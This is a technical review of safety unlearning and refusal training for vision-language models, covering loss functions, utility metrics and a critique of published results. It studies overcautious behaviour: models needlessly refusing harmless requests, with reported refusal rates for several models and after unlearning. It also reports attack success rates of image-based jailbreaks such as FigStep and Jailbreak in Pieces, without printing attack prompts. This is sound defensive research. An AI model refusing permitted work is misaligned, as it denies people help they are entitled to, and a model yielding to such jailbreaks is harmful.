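Chen and colleagues adapted RMU and NPO to LLaVA-1.5. For RMU, they used layers 4, 5 and 6 with c = 10, and paired each harmful query with a harmful reply. For NPO, they used only the harmful query, which is unusual because Yao and colleagues had found gradient ascent much more effective on answers alone than on questions and answers together.

Applying the text methods directly often made training unstable or caused the model to collapse. Chen and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on harmless image questions to each method's protective term. They weighted the combined protective loss at 1.0 for NPO and 1.2 for RMU. A VLM result described as "RMU" may thus depend on training that the original method did not include.

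### How supervised fine-tuning differs

Supervised safety fine-tuning (SFT) uses only examples of answers that the model should give:

L = ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + ℓ(harmless request, normal answer)

It never directly lowers the probability of a particular harmful answer. In the café example, it corresponds to the column with only the refusal term, where "Squeeze" still becomes less likely because "Sorry" becomes more likely. It also protects utility differently. Cross-entropy trains the model towards one chosen answer, while the KL term also preserves the original probabilities of all the alternatives. Yao and colleagues found that cross-entropy on harmless examples did not preserve ordinary performance well and that KL worked best.

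The method affects what a safe response looks like. Chen and colleagues sorted LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses to VLGuard's unsafe queries into three groups.

| Training | Harmful (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 30.1 | 5.7 |
| SFT | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 46.4 | 51.1 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 94.0 | 4.8 |

The RMU model is about as safe as the SFT model by this measure, but it hardly ever refuses, so target-string ASR could make it look very unsafe. Irrelevant answers are also worse than refusals for someone whose innocent question the model treats as harmful, because a refusal at least shows that the model has declined to answer.

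The three-term loss is a hybrid because it uses the same refusal term as SFT. Chakraborty and colleagues compared unlearning with SFT, but the two methods differed in both the harm term and how they protected utility. To isolate the effect of gradient ascent, an evaluator would have to train another model with the harm weight set to zero and everything else, including the data, unchanged.

### Which parameters to train

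Because Chakraborty and colleagues trained only the language model, a picture produces the same vectors before and after unlearning. If the unlearned model describes pictures less well, the language model must be the cause. Balaji and colleagues also tested training the image encoder alone, the connecting module alone, and the connecting module together with the language model. In a separate method, they identified the parts of the language model that most influence the other kind of input.

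Both groups saved memory with low-rank adapters (LoRA). Instead of changing a large matrix of parameters W, training leaves it frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + s × B × A

The number s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, which Balaji and colleagues used, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Both groups used QLoRA, which combines LoRA with storing the frozen parameters in a compressed 4-bit form. Since the original parameters don't change, anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can remove it and get the original model back.

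Unlearning with adapters can reduce the ASR slightly less than full fine-tuning does. In Chen and colleagues' tests on VLGuard, the ASR after RMU was 1.3% with full fine-tuning and 3.9% with adapters of rank 256. After NPO, the rates were 2.5% and 4.6%. Full fine-tuning and adapters gave almost the same accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs.

### Choosing the training data

With textual unlearning, the utility term covers only text questions. Chakraborty and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often get wrong. That loss doesn't directly protect answers about pictures, so any protection has to carry over from text. For multimodal unlearning they used VQA-v2, which includes pictures. Its answers are a single word or phrase, so the utility term covers only a few tokens per picture and may do little to preserve long descriptions.

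The harmless examples should also have the same format as the harmful ones. Yao and colleagues found that if the formats differ a lot, a model can learn to respond to the format rather than the content. This could be a problem for the multimodal version, which paired FigStep's images of written text with VQA-v2's ordinary photographs. The model could lower its loss by refusing whenever an image contains written text. Adding harmless text in the FigStep layout to the retain set would discourage this.

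Retain data that resembles the forget set, on the other hand, can interfere with unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text as the retain set than with harmless material from the hazardous subjects, which risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned. However, based on the gradient formula, the harmless questions closest to the forget set probably need the most protection, so a developer who leaves them out of the retain set should at least include them in the utility tests.

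### When to stop

Yao and colleagues kept training for three to five times as many batches after the harmful loss had risen sharply, because the model was still giving harmful replies. But when Zhang and colleagues used ascent to make a model forget 1% of the invented authors, the result was best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. The best stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern. Balaji and colleagues trained every model for a fixed 1,000 steps.

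Training for a fixed number of steps is easier to repeat, but it can stop one model before it has forgotten enough and another after it has collapsed. It is safer to save the model at regular intervals and measure attack success rate, degenerate output and utility on validation data. The developer should decide in advance how to choose among the saved versions, and should make the choice without using the final test requests. Otherwise, the chosen version may be the one that happened to do best on the test.

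### Newer methods

Recent methods mostly try to make the change more selective. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning* disables selected neurons, taking into account how they handle text and images, instead of changing the whole language model. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) keeps RMU's basic idea but proposes altering only selected features instead of disturbing all of them alike. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds label smoothing, which normally spreads a little of the target probability over other tokens. The last two methods were developed for text models, so their effect on image attacks needs separate testing.

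Other VLM methods change the examples, as *Words Before Pixels* does, or the loss, as *SafeEraser* does by adding a term meant to reduce needless refusals. With all of these methods, the developer must still decide how much change to harmless behaviour to accept, whether by setting a weight in the loss or by choosing a number of neurons or features.

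## Measuring lost ability and needless refusal

Researchers often report that an unlearning method "preserves utility", but they mean different things by it. They may mean that the model still answers short questions about pictures correctly, writes good long answers, gives the same answers as before, or accepts harmless requests that look like harmful ones. A model can do well on one of these after unlearning and badly on another, so an evaluator needs to test each one on both the original and the unlearned model.

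### Short questions about pictures

A common test is VQA-v2, which asks questions about photographs and has ten people's answers to each. A model's answer scores:

accuracy = min(n ÷ 3, 1)

Here n is the number of people who gave the same answer. If seven people said a bus was red and two said maroon, "red" scores 1 and "maroon" scores 0.67. The official scoring program applies the formula to every group of nine people and averages the results, which lowers "maroon" to 0.6. The model's accuracy is its average score over all the questions.

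Most VQA-v2 answers are only a word or two long, so the benchmark can miss damage to longer answers. Suppose that after unlearning, each token has a 1% chance of sending the model into repetitive nonsense. A one-token answer would avoid this 99% of the time, but a 200-token description would avoid it only 13% of the time (0.99^200).

VQA-v2 scores can also overstate the damage from unlearning. The formula requires a matching answer, so "The bus is red" scores 0 where "red" scores 1. A model that starts answering in full sentences after unlearning could therefore appear to have lost visual ability.

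The average can also hide changes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, before and after unlearning. After unlearning, it gets 80 questions wrong that it previously got right, and 50 right that it previously got wrong. Accuracy falls by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5.2 points. If most of the 80 lost answers were about kitchen knives, knowing that would be more useful to the developer than knowing the average.

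### Longer answers

Long answers have no single correct wording, so evaluators sometimes score them with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the prediction is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them, and the scale has no natural zero. A fall from 5 to 4 looks like a 20% loss, but with 10 added it becomes a fall from 15 to 14, or 7%. In both cases, the formula predicts that people would prefer the original answer 73% of the time. Reporting how often the original model's answer wins is clearer. A reward model that reads only text also can't check a description against the picture, so a fluent but false description could score well.

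Token diversity is the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number of tokens. It drops when a model repeats itself, so it is a quick check for one kind of degenerate output, but it is a poor measure of quality. If each word counts as a token, "The cat sits on the mat beside the door" scores 78% because "the" appears three times, while "Purple cat seven under quickly door" scores 100%. Longer texts also tend to repeat more words, so a model that replaces its paragraphs with "I cannot assist with this" gets a perfect score if the evaluator calculates diversity separately for each answer.

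ROUGE-L compares the new answer with the original model's, using the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. If the original model wrote "The cat sits on the mat", the equally good "A cat sits on a mat" scores 67%, while the false "The cat sits on the bed" scores 83%. A low score shows that the answers changed, but the new ones may be just as good.

### When utility scores disagree

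In *SafeEraser*, Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on several benchmarks after unlearning. GQA has questions about the contents of photographs, ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, and POPE has questions about whether a picture contains a certain object. MM-Vet questions require more open-ended answers. They also used GPT-4o to rate how well each model's answers to retain-set questions agreed with the original model's.

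| Training | Retain-set agreement | GQA | ScienceQA | POPE | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.3 | 67.8 | 85.4 | 27.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.5 | 1.3 |
| Ascent with retain-set training | 85.0 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 21.3 |
| Ascent with a KL term | 78.6 | 21.8 | 23.2 | 83.1 | 19.5 |
| Refusal training | 85.4 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 85.2 | 21.0 |

Ascent with retain-set training looks almost as good as refusal training on the retain set, but it scores 8.2 on GQA, compared with 60.5 for refusal training. Its ScienceQA score of zero is worse than guessing, so the model must have stopped giving answers in a form the test accepts. It may have written nonsense, or sentences where the test required a letter, and an evaluator would have to read the answers to find out which.

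Refusal training barely changed the three short-answer scores, but it cut the MM-Vet score by almost a quarter. On the 13B version of LLaVA, it cut MM-Vet from 30.4 to 18.5, again with little change in the other three. An evaluator using only short-answer tests would have concluded that refusal training did almost no harm.

After plain gradient ascent, the model scores 50.5 on POPE, about what random guessing would get on yes-or-no questions. That result accounts for nearly all of the model's remaining benchmark score. Chen and colleagues report an average of 15.3 for the model, but the eight separate scores they list average only 6.5, so the separate scores are safer to rely on.

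### SafeEraser and the Safe Answer Refusal Rate

SafeEraser contains 3,000 images, 2,400 of them harmful, and 28,800 question-and-answer pairs. It covers six categories of harm: illegal activity, weapons, violence, hate speech, sex and privacy. Each category has ten keywords, with 40 harmful images per keyword.

A third of the pairs form the forget set and another third form the retain set. The retain set is closely related to the harmful material. Some of its questions are about the same keywords, such as why people shouldn't drink before driving, and others are about harmless details of the same images, such as what someone is wearing.

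Many forget-set questions are harmful only because of the picture, as is the café customer's "How do I make what is in the picture?" If the customer attaches a photograph of a paper aeroplane instead of the lemonade, the assistant should answer. Chen and colleagues found that unlearned models failed on questions like this because the models had learned to react to the wording. The paper calls this failure over-forgetting. The Safe Answer Refusal Rate (SARR) is the share of forget-set questions that a model refuses when the picture is harmless.

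The last third of the pairs, the prompt decouple set, is meant to fix this. It combines forget-set questions with harmless pictures and uses the original model's replies as the correct answers. The Prompt Decouple loss is the ordinary training loss on these pairs. For methods based on gradient ascent, the total loss is:

L = −α × forget loss + β × retain loss + γ × Prompt Decouple loss

The target response to the same question now depends on the picture, so the model can't do well in training by reacting to the words alone.

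| Training | 7B: SARR (%) | 7B with Prompt Decouple (%) | 13B: SARR (%) | 13B with Prompt Decouple (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 28.5 | 100.0 | 31.4 |
| Ascent with retain-set training | 100.0 | 28.0 | 98.6 | 32.3 |
| Ascent with a KL term | 100.0 | 28.9 | 100.0 | 28.8 |
| Refusal training | 100.0 | 30.3 | 100.0 | 27.3 |

Chen and colleagues report that SARR fell by 79.5%, but these rates don't support that figure. The average fell by about 70%, from 99.8% to 29.4%, and the largest reduction in any row was 73%. They also acknowledge that SARR does not reach zero and that over-forgetting is not fully resolved. The original models had a SARR of zero, so even the best unlearned model fails on more than a quarter of the questions the original models handled. SARR also varied widely by topic. With the Prompt Decouple loss, it was 2% to 13% for questions about sex but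 57% to 65% for those about privacy.

Despite its name, SARR counts meaningless text as well as refusals, because GPT-4o, which judged the responses, was instructed to count both. After gradient ascent, the models never refused harmful requests, so their SARR of 100% probably consists of meaningless text. After refusal training, they refused practically every harmful request, so the same 100% probably consists of refusals. The user gets no answer in either case, but the developer has a different problem to fix in each. Chen and colleagues describe a split between training and test data only for the forget set, so they may have calculated SARR on pairs that the models had trained on. If so, the rate for new pairs could be higher.

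The Prompt Decouple loss also improved ordinary abilities. On the 7B model, it raised the GQA score after ascent with retain-set training from 8.2 to 57.7. But it sometimes made the model less safe. After ascent with a KL term, it raised the ASR on new hate speech requests from 7.3% to 21.1%. The benefits also depend on the weights. When Chen and colleagues set α to 1.5 and the other two weights to 0.25, both methods they tried had a SARR of 100% and a ScienceQA score of zero.

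### Harmless requests that look alarming

SARR uses only questions from the forget set. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test, with 300 harmless requests whose images might make a model refuse. A third of the images contain something that only looks dangerous, such as a model dinosaur at a zoo. Another third show harm in order to oppose it, such as a prohibition sign over a scene of domestic violence. The remaining requests would be harmful only if read in an unlikely way. In one, a girl is holding a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to put "it" in a cage.

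Human raters found that Claude 3 Opus refused 76% of the requests on its website and 31% through its API, while GPT-4o refused 2% and 8%. Qwen-VL-Chat had the highest rate among the open models, at 16%. These results are from 2024, and current models may refuse at different rates. Still, the difference between Claude's website and API is a good reason to test a model in the form people will use.

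Li and colleagues also made harmful versions of the requests by adding explicit malice, and found that safer models tended to refuse more of the harmless requests. Evaluators should look for this pattern after unlearning. MOSSBench measures only willingness to answer, because any direct attempt counts as compliance even if it is wrong. For 9% of the benchmark's requests, a majority of five annotators thought an AI could not answer without giving harmful content, so a refusal rate of a few per cent is not necessarily a fault.

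*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models. When a harmless question came with a harmful image, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. Without an image, refusal rates were below 7%.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) uses images of written instructions, some harmful and some harmless, such as how to make a cake. This kind of test can show whether unlearning with FigStep has made a model refuse any image with writing in it.

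VLGuard's harmless questions can serve the same purpose. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) counts refusals on them with VLGuard's own phrase list, which includes expressions such as "self-care" and "harm reduction" that a helpful answer might contain. It therefore treats the result as an upper bound on needless refusal. The bound holds only if the list catches every real refusal, and it may miss some because Balaji and colleagues found that unlearned models sometimes refuse in unusual ways.

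### Damage near the forgotten material

Harmful instructions and a cake recipe can share features such as numbered steps and phrases like "fill A with B", so unlearning the instructions may also damage the model's ability to give the recipe. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for this damage after safety unlearning. It defines a knowledge hole as a loss of ability on harmless inputs that the model represents similarly to the forget set.

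To find these holes, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from forget-set answers and keep the structure. GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests with the same structure on topics such as cooking and home repair. In one request, the user describes two ways to open a stubborn jar and asks for others. The researchers checked all 800 requests by hand, and GPT-4o rated the models' answers from 1 to 10. They unlearned each model with 6,128 examples from SafeEraser as the forget set and questions from ScienceQA as the retain set.

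| Model and method | ASR (%) | MM-Vet | Answer quality (1–10) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 65.0 | 23.8 | 7.17 | 1.3 |
| Ascent with a KL term | 60.3 | 24.2 | 2.85 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Refusal training | 5.4 | 23.4 | 3.96 | 32.5 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 25.3 | 1.47 | 2.9 |
| SPAR | 0.0 | 25.4 | 7.07 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, original | 17.0 | 47.3 | 7.19 | 3.5 |
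| Ascent with a KL term | 24.8 | 53.1 | 7.13 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.02 | 0.6 |
| Refusal training | 5.6 | 56.9 | 2.67 | 30.5 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 44.3 | 1.19 | 6.9 |
| SPAR | 80.3 | 54.0 | 7.16 | 3.5 |

RMU shows the problem most clearly. After RMU, LLaVA's MM-Vet score rose slightly, but the quality rating of its answers to the 800 requests fell from 7.17 to 1.47. You and colleagues describe this as a loss of more than 79%. Since the lowest possible rating is 1, the drop was 92% of the largest possible. The model refused only 2.9% of the requests, so counting refusals would have missed almost all of the damage.

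You et al. call knowledge holes a systematic consequence of unlearning, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Gradient ascent with a KL term did no such damage to Qwen, although it also failed to make the model safer. It seriously damaged LLaVA while barely lowering the attack success rate.

The choice of retain set may also have made the damage worse. You et al. chose ScienceQA questions because they were far from the harmful material, whereas SafeEraser's retain set covers the same keywords and images. The loss functions that You et al. list for NPO and refusal training have no term for harmless examples, which may be why NPO destroyed both models. RMU's loss did have such a term, but the damage was still severe.

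The proposed repair, SPAR, modifies RMU. It runs each forget-set example through a frozen copy of the model, already fine-tuned on the retain set, and finds the two directions in which the copy's activations vary most. SPAR assumes these directions represent general patterns such as sentence structure, so it filters them out of the activations of the model being trained before calculating the forget loss. This keeps unlearning from penalising those patterns. SPAR also trains the model to predict the ordinary words in forget-set answers, with the content words masked and the image blank.

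On LLaVA, SPAR kept the ASR at zero and restored answer quality almost completely, but this depended on the loss weights. In separate experiments, halving the weight of the forget loss raised the ASR to 73%, and tripling the weight of the retain loss raised it to 67%. Cutting the retain weight to a third of its usual value left the ASR at zero but lowered answer quality to 3.24.

On Qwen, SPAR made the model much less safe, raising the ASR from 17% to 80%. Every utility score in the table was close to or better than the original model's, so a developer who didn't measure ASR again would have thought the repair had worked. With the filter off, the ASR was 18.7%, still no improvement on the original model. You and colleagues suggest that the filter mistook refusals for a general pattern and shielded them from the forget loss. This explanation seems incomplete, since shielding refusals should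 not make a model refuse less.

### Lessons from forgetting facts and people

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how well VLMs forget facts about people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Its benchmark, GEMMU, corrects mistakes that could also occur in a safety evaluation, though the paper's results are not evidence about safety unlearning.

GEMMU covers 139 real-world concepts, each in either the forget set or the retain set. The researchers trained models on five images of each concept and tested them on ten others, with reworded questions. Some questions came with an image and others named the concept in text. Models seemed to have forgotten more of the forget set and kept more of the retain set when tested on the training examples than on new ones. This gap was much larger for questions with images than for text-only ones.

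Many earlier benchmarks teach a model about invented people and then make it forget them. Chew and colleagues found that NPO removed this kind of knowledge quickly, mostly in the first pass through the data, while real-world knowledge faded much more slowly. In principle, a developer can remove newly taught facts at no cost by going back to the model as it was before. For knowledge from the original training, Chew and colleagues derive a minimum cost:

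loss of other abilities ≥ μγ² ÷ (2K²) − ε₀γ ÷ K

Here γ is how far the model's score on the target knowledge must fall, and K is the most that score can change per unit of distance the parameters move. The parameters must therefore move at least γ ÷ K. The proof assumes that moving them a distance d reduces other abilities by at least μd²/2 − ε₀d, where μ sets how fast the damage grows and ε₀ allows for some initial improvement. Substituting γ ÷ K for d gives the formula. If ε₀ is close to zero, twice as much forgetting makes the minimum loss four times as large. But the result depends mainly on the assumption that damage grows in this way, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong one.

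They also found that settings can decide which method does better. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU clearly beat ascent with a KL term at a learning rate of 0.00001 but lost by a wide margin at 0.00005. They therefore tried several settings for each of nine methods and chose the settings using only training examples. Two of the older and simpler methods did best. Ascent with retain-set training came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B. SCRUB, which moves the model's outputs away from the original's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set, came first on Qwen and fourth on LLaVA.

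Neither method solved the problem. On LLaVA, ascent with retain-set training cut multiple-choice accuracy on new images of forgotten concepts from 74.9% to 4.3%, but it also cut accuracy on retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%. SCRUB did much less damage to retained concepts on Qwen, but the model still correctly answered 41% of text-only multiple-choice questions about forgotten concepts.

RMU had an even larger gap between images and text. On Qwen, multiple-choice accuracy for forgotten concepts fell from 88.8% to 2.5% with images but only from 86.3% to 83.9% in text. Chew and colleagues conclude that the model no longer recognises the pictures but still knows the facts. But the questions have four options, so a model that only failed to recognise a landmark should still guess correctly about 25% of the time. An accuracy of 2.5% suggests that Qwen also stopped answering normally when shown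 these images.

### A minimum test battery

The sample sizes below are a practical starting point for one unlearned model.

| What to test | Requests | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers about pictures | 1,000 VQA-v2 questions | Accuracy, and answers in an unusable form |
| Long answers about pictures | 200 requests that need at least a paragraph | How often people prefer each model's answer |
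| Questions without a picture | 200 typed questions, half needing long answers | Accuracy, and preferences for the long answers |
| Alarming but harmless requests | The 300 in MOSSBench, plus harmless versions of the attacks used to measure ASR | Needless refusals |
| Forget-set questions with harmless pictures | 300 with new pictures and new wording | Needless refusals and wrong answers |
| Harmless tasks structured like harmful answers | 200 on everyday topics | Answer quality and needless refusals |

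As in the ASR tests, raters should not know which model wrote an answer, and none of these requests should be used to train the model or choose its settings. In every test, the evaluator should count degenerate output separately from refusals.

A developer who compares several methods, including SFT, should try a similar number of settings for each. The developer should also keep the test results separate, even when calculating a combined score, because an average can hide a failure on one test.

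The evaluator should also measure the original model instead of copying its scores from a paper. Before any unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 31 on MM-Vet in Weng and colleagues' tests, 27.5 in Chen and colleagues' and 23.8 in You and colleagues'. Comparing an unlearned model's score with the wrong baseline could show a loss of about seven points that unlearning did not cause.

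## A worked reading of the 2024 textual unlearning study

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether unlearning with text alone would protect a VLM against image attacks. They reported that it cut ASR to below 8% for both text-based and vision-text attacks and preserved utility. They also concluded that training on image-text data brought no benefit and took about six times as long. The two main models are now old, but the study gives enough detail to check most of its claims.

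### The five versions of each model

Chakraborty and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, whose language model is Mistral. They compared five versions of each.

| Version | Harmful training examples | Harmless training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None |
| Textual unlearning | PKU-SafeRLHF | TruthfulQA |
| Multimodal unlearning | FigStep | VQA-v2 |
| SFT on FigStep | FigStep | VQA-v2 |
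| SFT on JailBreakV | JailBreakV-28K | VQA-v2 |

Training changed only the language model in every version. The two unlearning versions used the three-term loss, while the SFT versions learned to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests and the original model's answers to harmless ones.

Unlearning requires harmful answers as well as harmful requests. PKU-SafeRLHF includes both, but FigStep has only requests, so Chakraborty and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B's own replies as the harmful answers. Human raters later judged only about 54% of that model's replies to FigStep to be harmful. Chakraborty and colleagues don't mention filtering the replies, so nearly half of the answers that multimodal unlearning trained the models to avoid may have been harmless.

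The study measured safety with Llama Guard and a list of refusal phrases, and had three volunteers rate a sample of responses. It measured utility with VQA-v2 accuracy and a reward model's scores on TruthfulQA and LLaVA-Instruct, a set of image questions that need longer answers. In the table, each ASR cell lists the classifier ASR and then the target-string ASR, as percentages.

| Version | PKU test prompts | Jailbreak in Pieces | Mini JailBreakV | VQA-v2 accuracy | TruthfulQA reward | LLaVA-Instruct reward | Training hours |
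|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5**, original | 16.22 / 48.44 | 75.69 / 90.97 | 37.50 / 66.43 | 68.17 | 0.49 | −0.31 | – |
| Textual unlearning | 6.00 / 3.56 | 7.52 / 7.97 | 1.79 / 5.07 | 68.54 | 0.31 | −0.48 | 2.21 |
| Multimodal unlearning | 11.11 / 31.56 | 28.47 / 43.75 | 21.03 / 33.38 | 66.44 | 0.25 | −0.54 | 14.71 |
| SFT on FigStep | 15.11 / 43.33 | 61.11 / 89.58 | 38.22 / 58.57 | 67.89 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 13.68 |
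| SFT on JailBreakV | 9.78 / 24.44 | 7.86 / 8.33 | 6.79 / 0.00 | 68.45 | 0.27 | −0.47 | 14.26 |
| **LLaVA-1.6**, original | 12.22 / 47.56 | 54.86 / 68.06 | 40.72 / 64.64 | 75.65 | 1.25 | 0.96 | – |
| Textual unlearning | 5.93 / 1.78 | 2.08 / 1.39 | 1.57 / 4.86 | 75.54 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 2.26 |
| Multimodal unlearning | 10.11 / 29.72 | 26.84 / 40.29 | 19.97 / 32.09 | 74.20 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 14.77 |
| SFT on FigStep | 11.47 / 41.59 | 53.31 / 64.44 | 39.17 / 56.43 | 75.10 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 13.98 |
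| SFT on JailBreakV | 7.64 / 22.89 | 4.85 / 7.45 | 5.28 / 0.00 | 75.52 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 14.30 |

### How far the attack success rate fell

The most impressive result is on Jailbreak in Pieces, where the typed instruction doesn't name the harmful thing in the picture. Textual unlearning cut LLaVA-1.5's classifier ASR from 75.69% to 7.52%, even though it used no pictures. If the test had 144 items, successes fell from 109 to about 11, far more than sampling error could explain. (7.52% of 144 is 10.8, so the figure may be an average over several runs, though the study doesn't mention any.)

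The fall in attack success rate on mini JailBreakV, from 37.50% to 1.79%, is weaker evidence about image-based attacks. Most JailBreakV items are typed jailbreaks with a picture attached, so a model could resist them by handling text better.

On plain typed requests, the improvement looks much larger when measured by target-string ASR than by classifier ASR. On the PKU test prompts, target-string ASR fell from 48.44% to 3.56%, while classifier ASR fell from 16.22% to 6.00%. Target-string matching checks for the same kind of refusal that unlearning had taught the model. Of an estimated 450 responses from the unlearned model, Llama Guard marked 27 as unsafe, but only 16 lacked a refusal phrase. At least 11 responses therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still marked unsafe.

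SFT on JailBreakV shows the same problem more clearly. After this training, every LLaVA-1.5 response on mini JailBreakV contained a refusal phrase, so the target-string ASR was 0.00%, yet Llama Guard marked 6.79% of the responses unsafe. The textually unlearned model scored 5.07% by target strings and 1.79% by Llama Guard, so the two metrics disagree about which model is safer.

The human ratings help decide which judge to trust. The volunteers rated LLaVA-1.5's responses without knowing which version of the model produced them, scoring each response 1 if harmful, 0 if harmless and 0.5 if they were unsure. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.90).

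| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | PKU test prompts (%) | Jailbreak in Pieces (%) | FigStep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.15 | 92.00 | 53.84 |
| Textual unlearning | 1.92 | 7.69 | 5.7 |
| Multimodal unlearning | 5.2 | 16.15 | 4.61 |
| SFT on FigStep | 26.92 | 32.69 | 30.76 |
| SFT on JailBreakV | 4.00 | 19.2 | 16.53 |

These ratings support the main finding and also cover FigStep, for which the study gives no automatic scores. But each volunteer rated only 252 responses. If these were split evenly, each rate in the table would come from about 17 responses, and a single response would change it by about 6 percentage points. Samples of that size are enough to show that textual unlearning made a large difference, but not to rank it against multimodal unlearning.

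On the PKU prompts, the volunteers judged 46% of the original model's responses harmful, while Llama Guard flagged 16%. After textual unlearning, the volunteers judged about 2% harmful, while Llama Guard flagged 6%. Llama Guard therefore seems to have understated the improvement here. Balaji and colleagues found the opposite tendency in a later version of the classifier.

Chakraborty and colleagues say that human ratings gave much lower attack success rates (ASRs) than the automatic judges, especially on FigStep. Their published figures don't support this for the original model, whose human-judged ASR of 92% on Jailbreak in Pieces was higher than both automatic rates.

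### Whether utility was preserved

The claim that unlearning preserved utility fits LLaVA-1.6 better than LLaVA-1.5. After textual unlearning, LLaVA-1.6's VQA-v2 accuracy fell by 0.11 points, its TruthfulQA reward fell from 1.25 to 1.20, and its LLaVA-Instruct reward didn't change. LLaVA-1.5 also kept its VQA-v2 accuracy, even though its retain set contained no pictures, but its reward fell from 0.49 to 0.31 on TruthfulQA and from −0.31 to −0.48 on LLaVA-Instruct.

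The size of these losses is hard to judge because the study gives only averages. An average loss of 0.18 points of reward could mean that every answer lost that amount, in which case the usual formula predicts that people would prefer the original answer about 54% of the time. It could also mean that nine answers in ten stayed the same and the tenth lost 1.8 points, in which case the formula predicts that people would prefer the original version of that tenth answer about 86% of the time.

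Token diversity is also inconclusive. On the TruthfulQA test questions, textual unlearning raised LLaVA-1.5's diversity from 0.75 to 0.88, which the study treats as an improvement, but the reward fell. Shorter answers or more refusals could explain both changes, and the study reports neither answer length nor refusal rate. On LLaVA-Instruct, diversity fell from 0.90 to 0.85.

*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used only VQA-v2 to measure utility on images, and LLaVA-1.5 appears to have lost nothing on that test. The LLaVA-Instruct test was added later, and without its longer questions the model's loss on image tasks would have gone unnoticed.

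The study also doesn't count degenerate output. It prints five sample replies from the multimodally unlearned LLaVA-1.5 to harmful requests. Three are refusals, although one stops after "I cannot provide". Another says the activity "is related to homeowners" and asks what the ways are. The last urges the user to try out some weapons, then breaks off. Five hand-picked replies can't show how often the model's output is degenerate, but they are a reason to measure it.

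### Text data or broader data

Chakraborty and colleagues found that textual unlearning was more effective than multimodal unlearning and needed less compute. The two forget sets differ in much more than modality, so the first finding doesn't show that text is the better kind of training data. PKU-SafeRLHF covers a wide range of harmful requests, while FigStep is much smaller and uses a single visual layout. The retain sets and the sources of the harmful answers also differed.

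The two SFT versions show how much the choice of harmful data can matter. Both trained on images with the same method, but one used FigStep and the other the more varied JailBreakV. On Jailbreak in Pieces, LLaVA-1.5's classifier ASR was 61.11% after training on FigStep and 7.86% after training on JailBreakV, a difference of 53 points. The gap between multimodal and textual unlearning on that test was only 21 points. FigStep's narrow coverage could therefore account for that whole gap, even if training on images is no worse than training on text.

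The study omits an obvious experiment, multimodal unlearning on JailBreakV, which Balaji and colleagues ran two years later. A cleaner experiment would use the same requests and harmful answers in both conditions, with the requests typed for textual unlearning and written in images for multimodal unlearning.

Chakraborty and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They attribute the weaker result of multimodal unlearning to the limited coverage of its data, and list this among the study's limitations as a possible source of bias. The earlier version concludes that the coverage of harm in the training data matters far more than whether the data include images. That is a reasonable reading of the SFT results, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that image-text data offer no benefit, since the study never tested unlearning with image-text data of similar coverage.

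SFT on JailBreakV also comes close to textual unlearning on some measures. On Jailbreak in Pieces, LLaVA-1.5's classifier rates of 7.86% and 7.52% differ by about half a response out of 144, and the two versions lost about the same amount of reward. Textual unlearning has a clearer lead on mini JailBreakV, where Llama Guard flagged about 5 of its 280 responses, compared with 19 for SFT. That lead is more impressive because the SFT version had trained on items from the same collection. The volunteers' ratings on Jailbreak in Pieces also favoured textual unlearning, 7.69% against 19.2%, but they covered only about 17 responses for each version, so the gap is about two responses.

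Textual unlearning took less time and energy than multimodal unlearning, though the absolute savings were small. On a single L4 graphics processor, it took about two and a quarter hours and used 0.168 kilowatt-hours, which the study equates to 67 grams of carbon dioxide. The multimodal runs took about 14 hours and produced 428 grams. For a developer, 12 extra hours on one processor would hardly matter if image-text data made the model safer. Collecting the data is likely to cost far more, and this favors text because large sets of harmful text already exist.

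### Unlearning against SFT

Multimodal unlearning and SFT on FigStep use the same harmful requests, so they allow a fairer comparison. Unlearning did much better, with a classifier ASR of 28.47% on Jailbreak in Pieces, compared with 61.11% for SFT.

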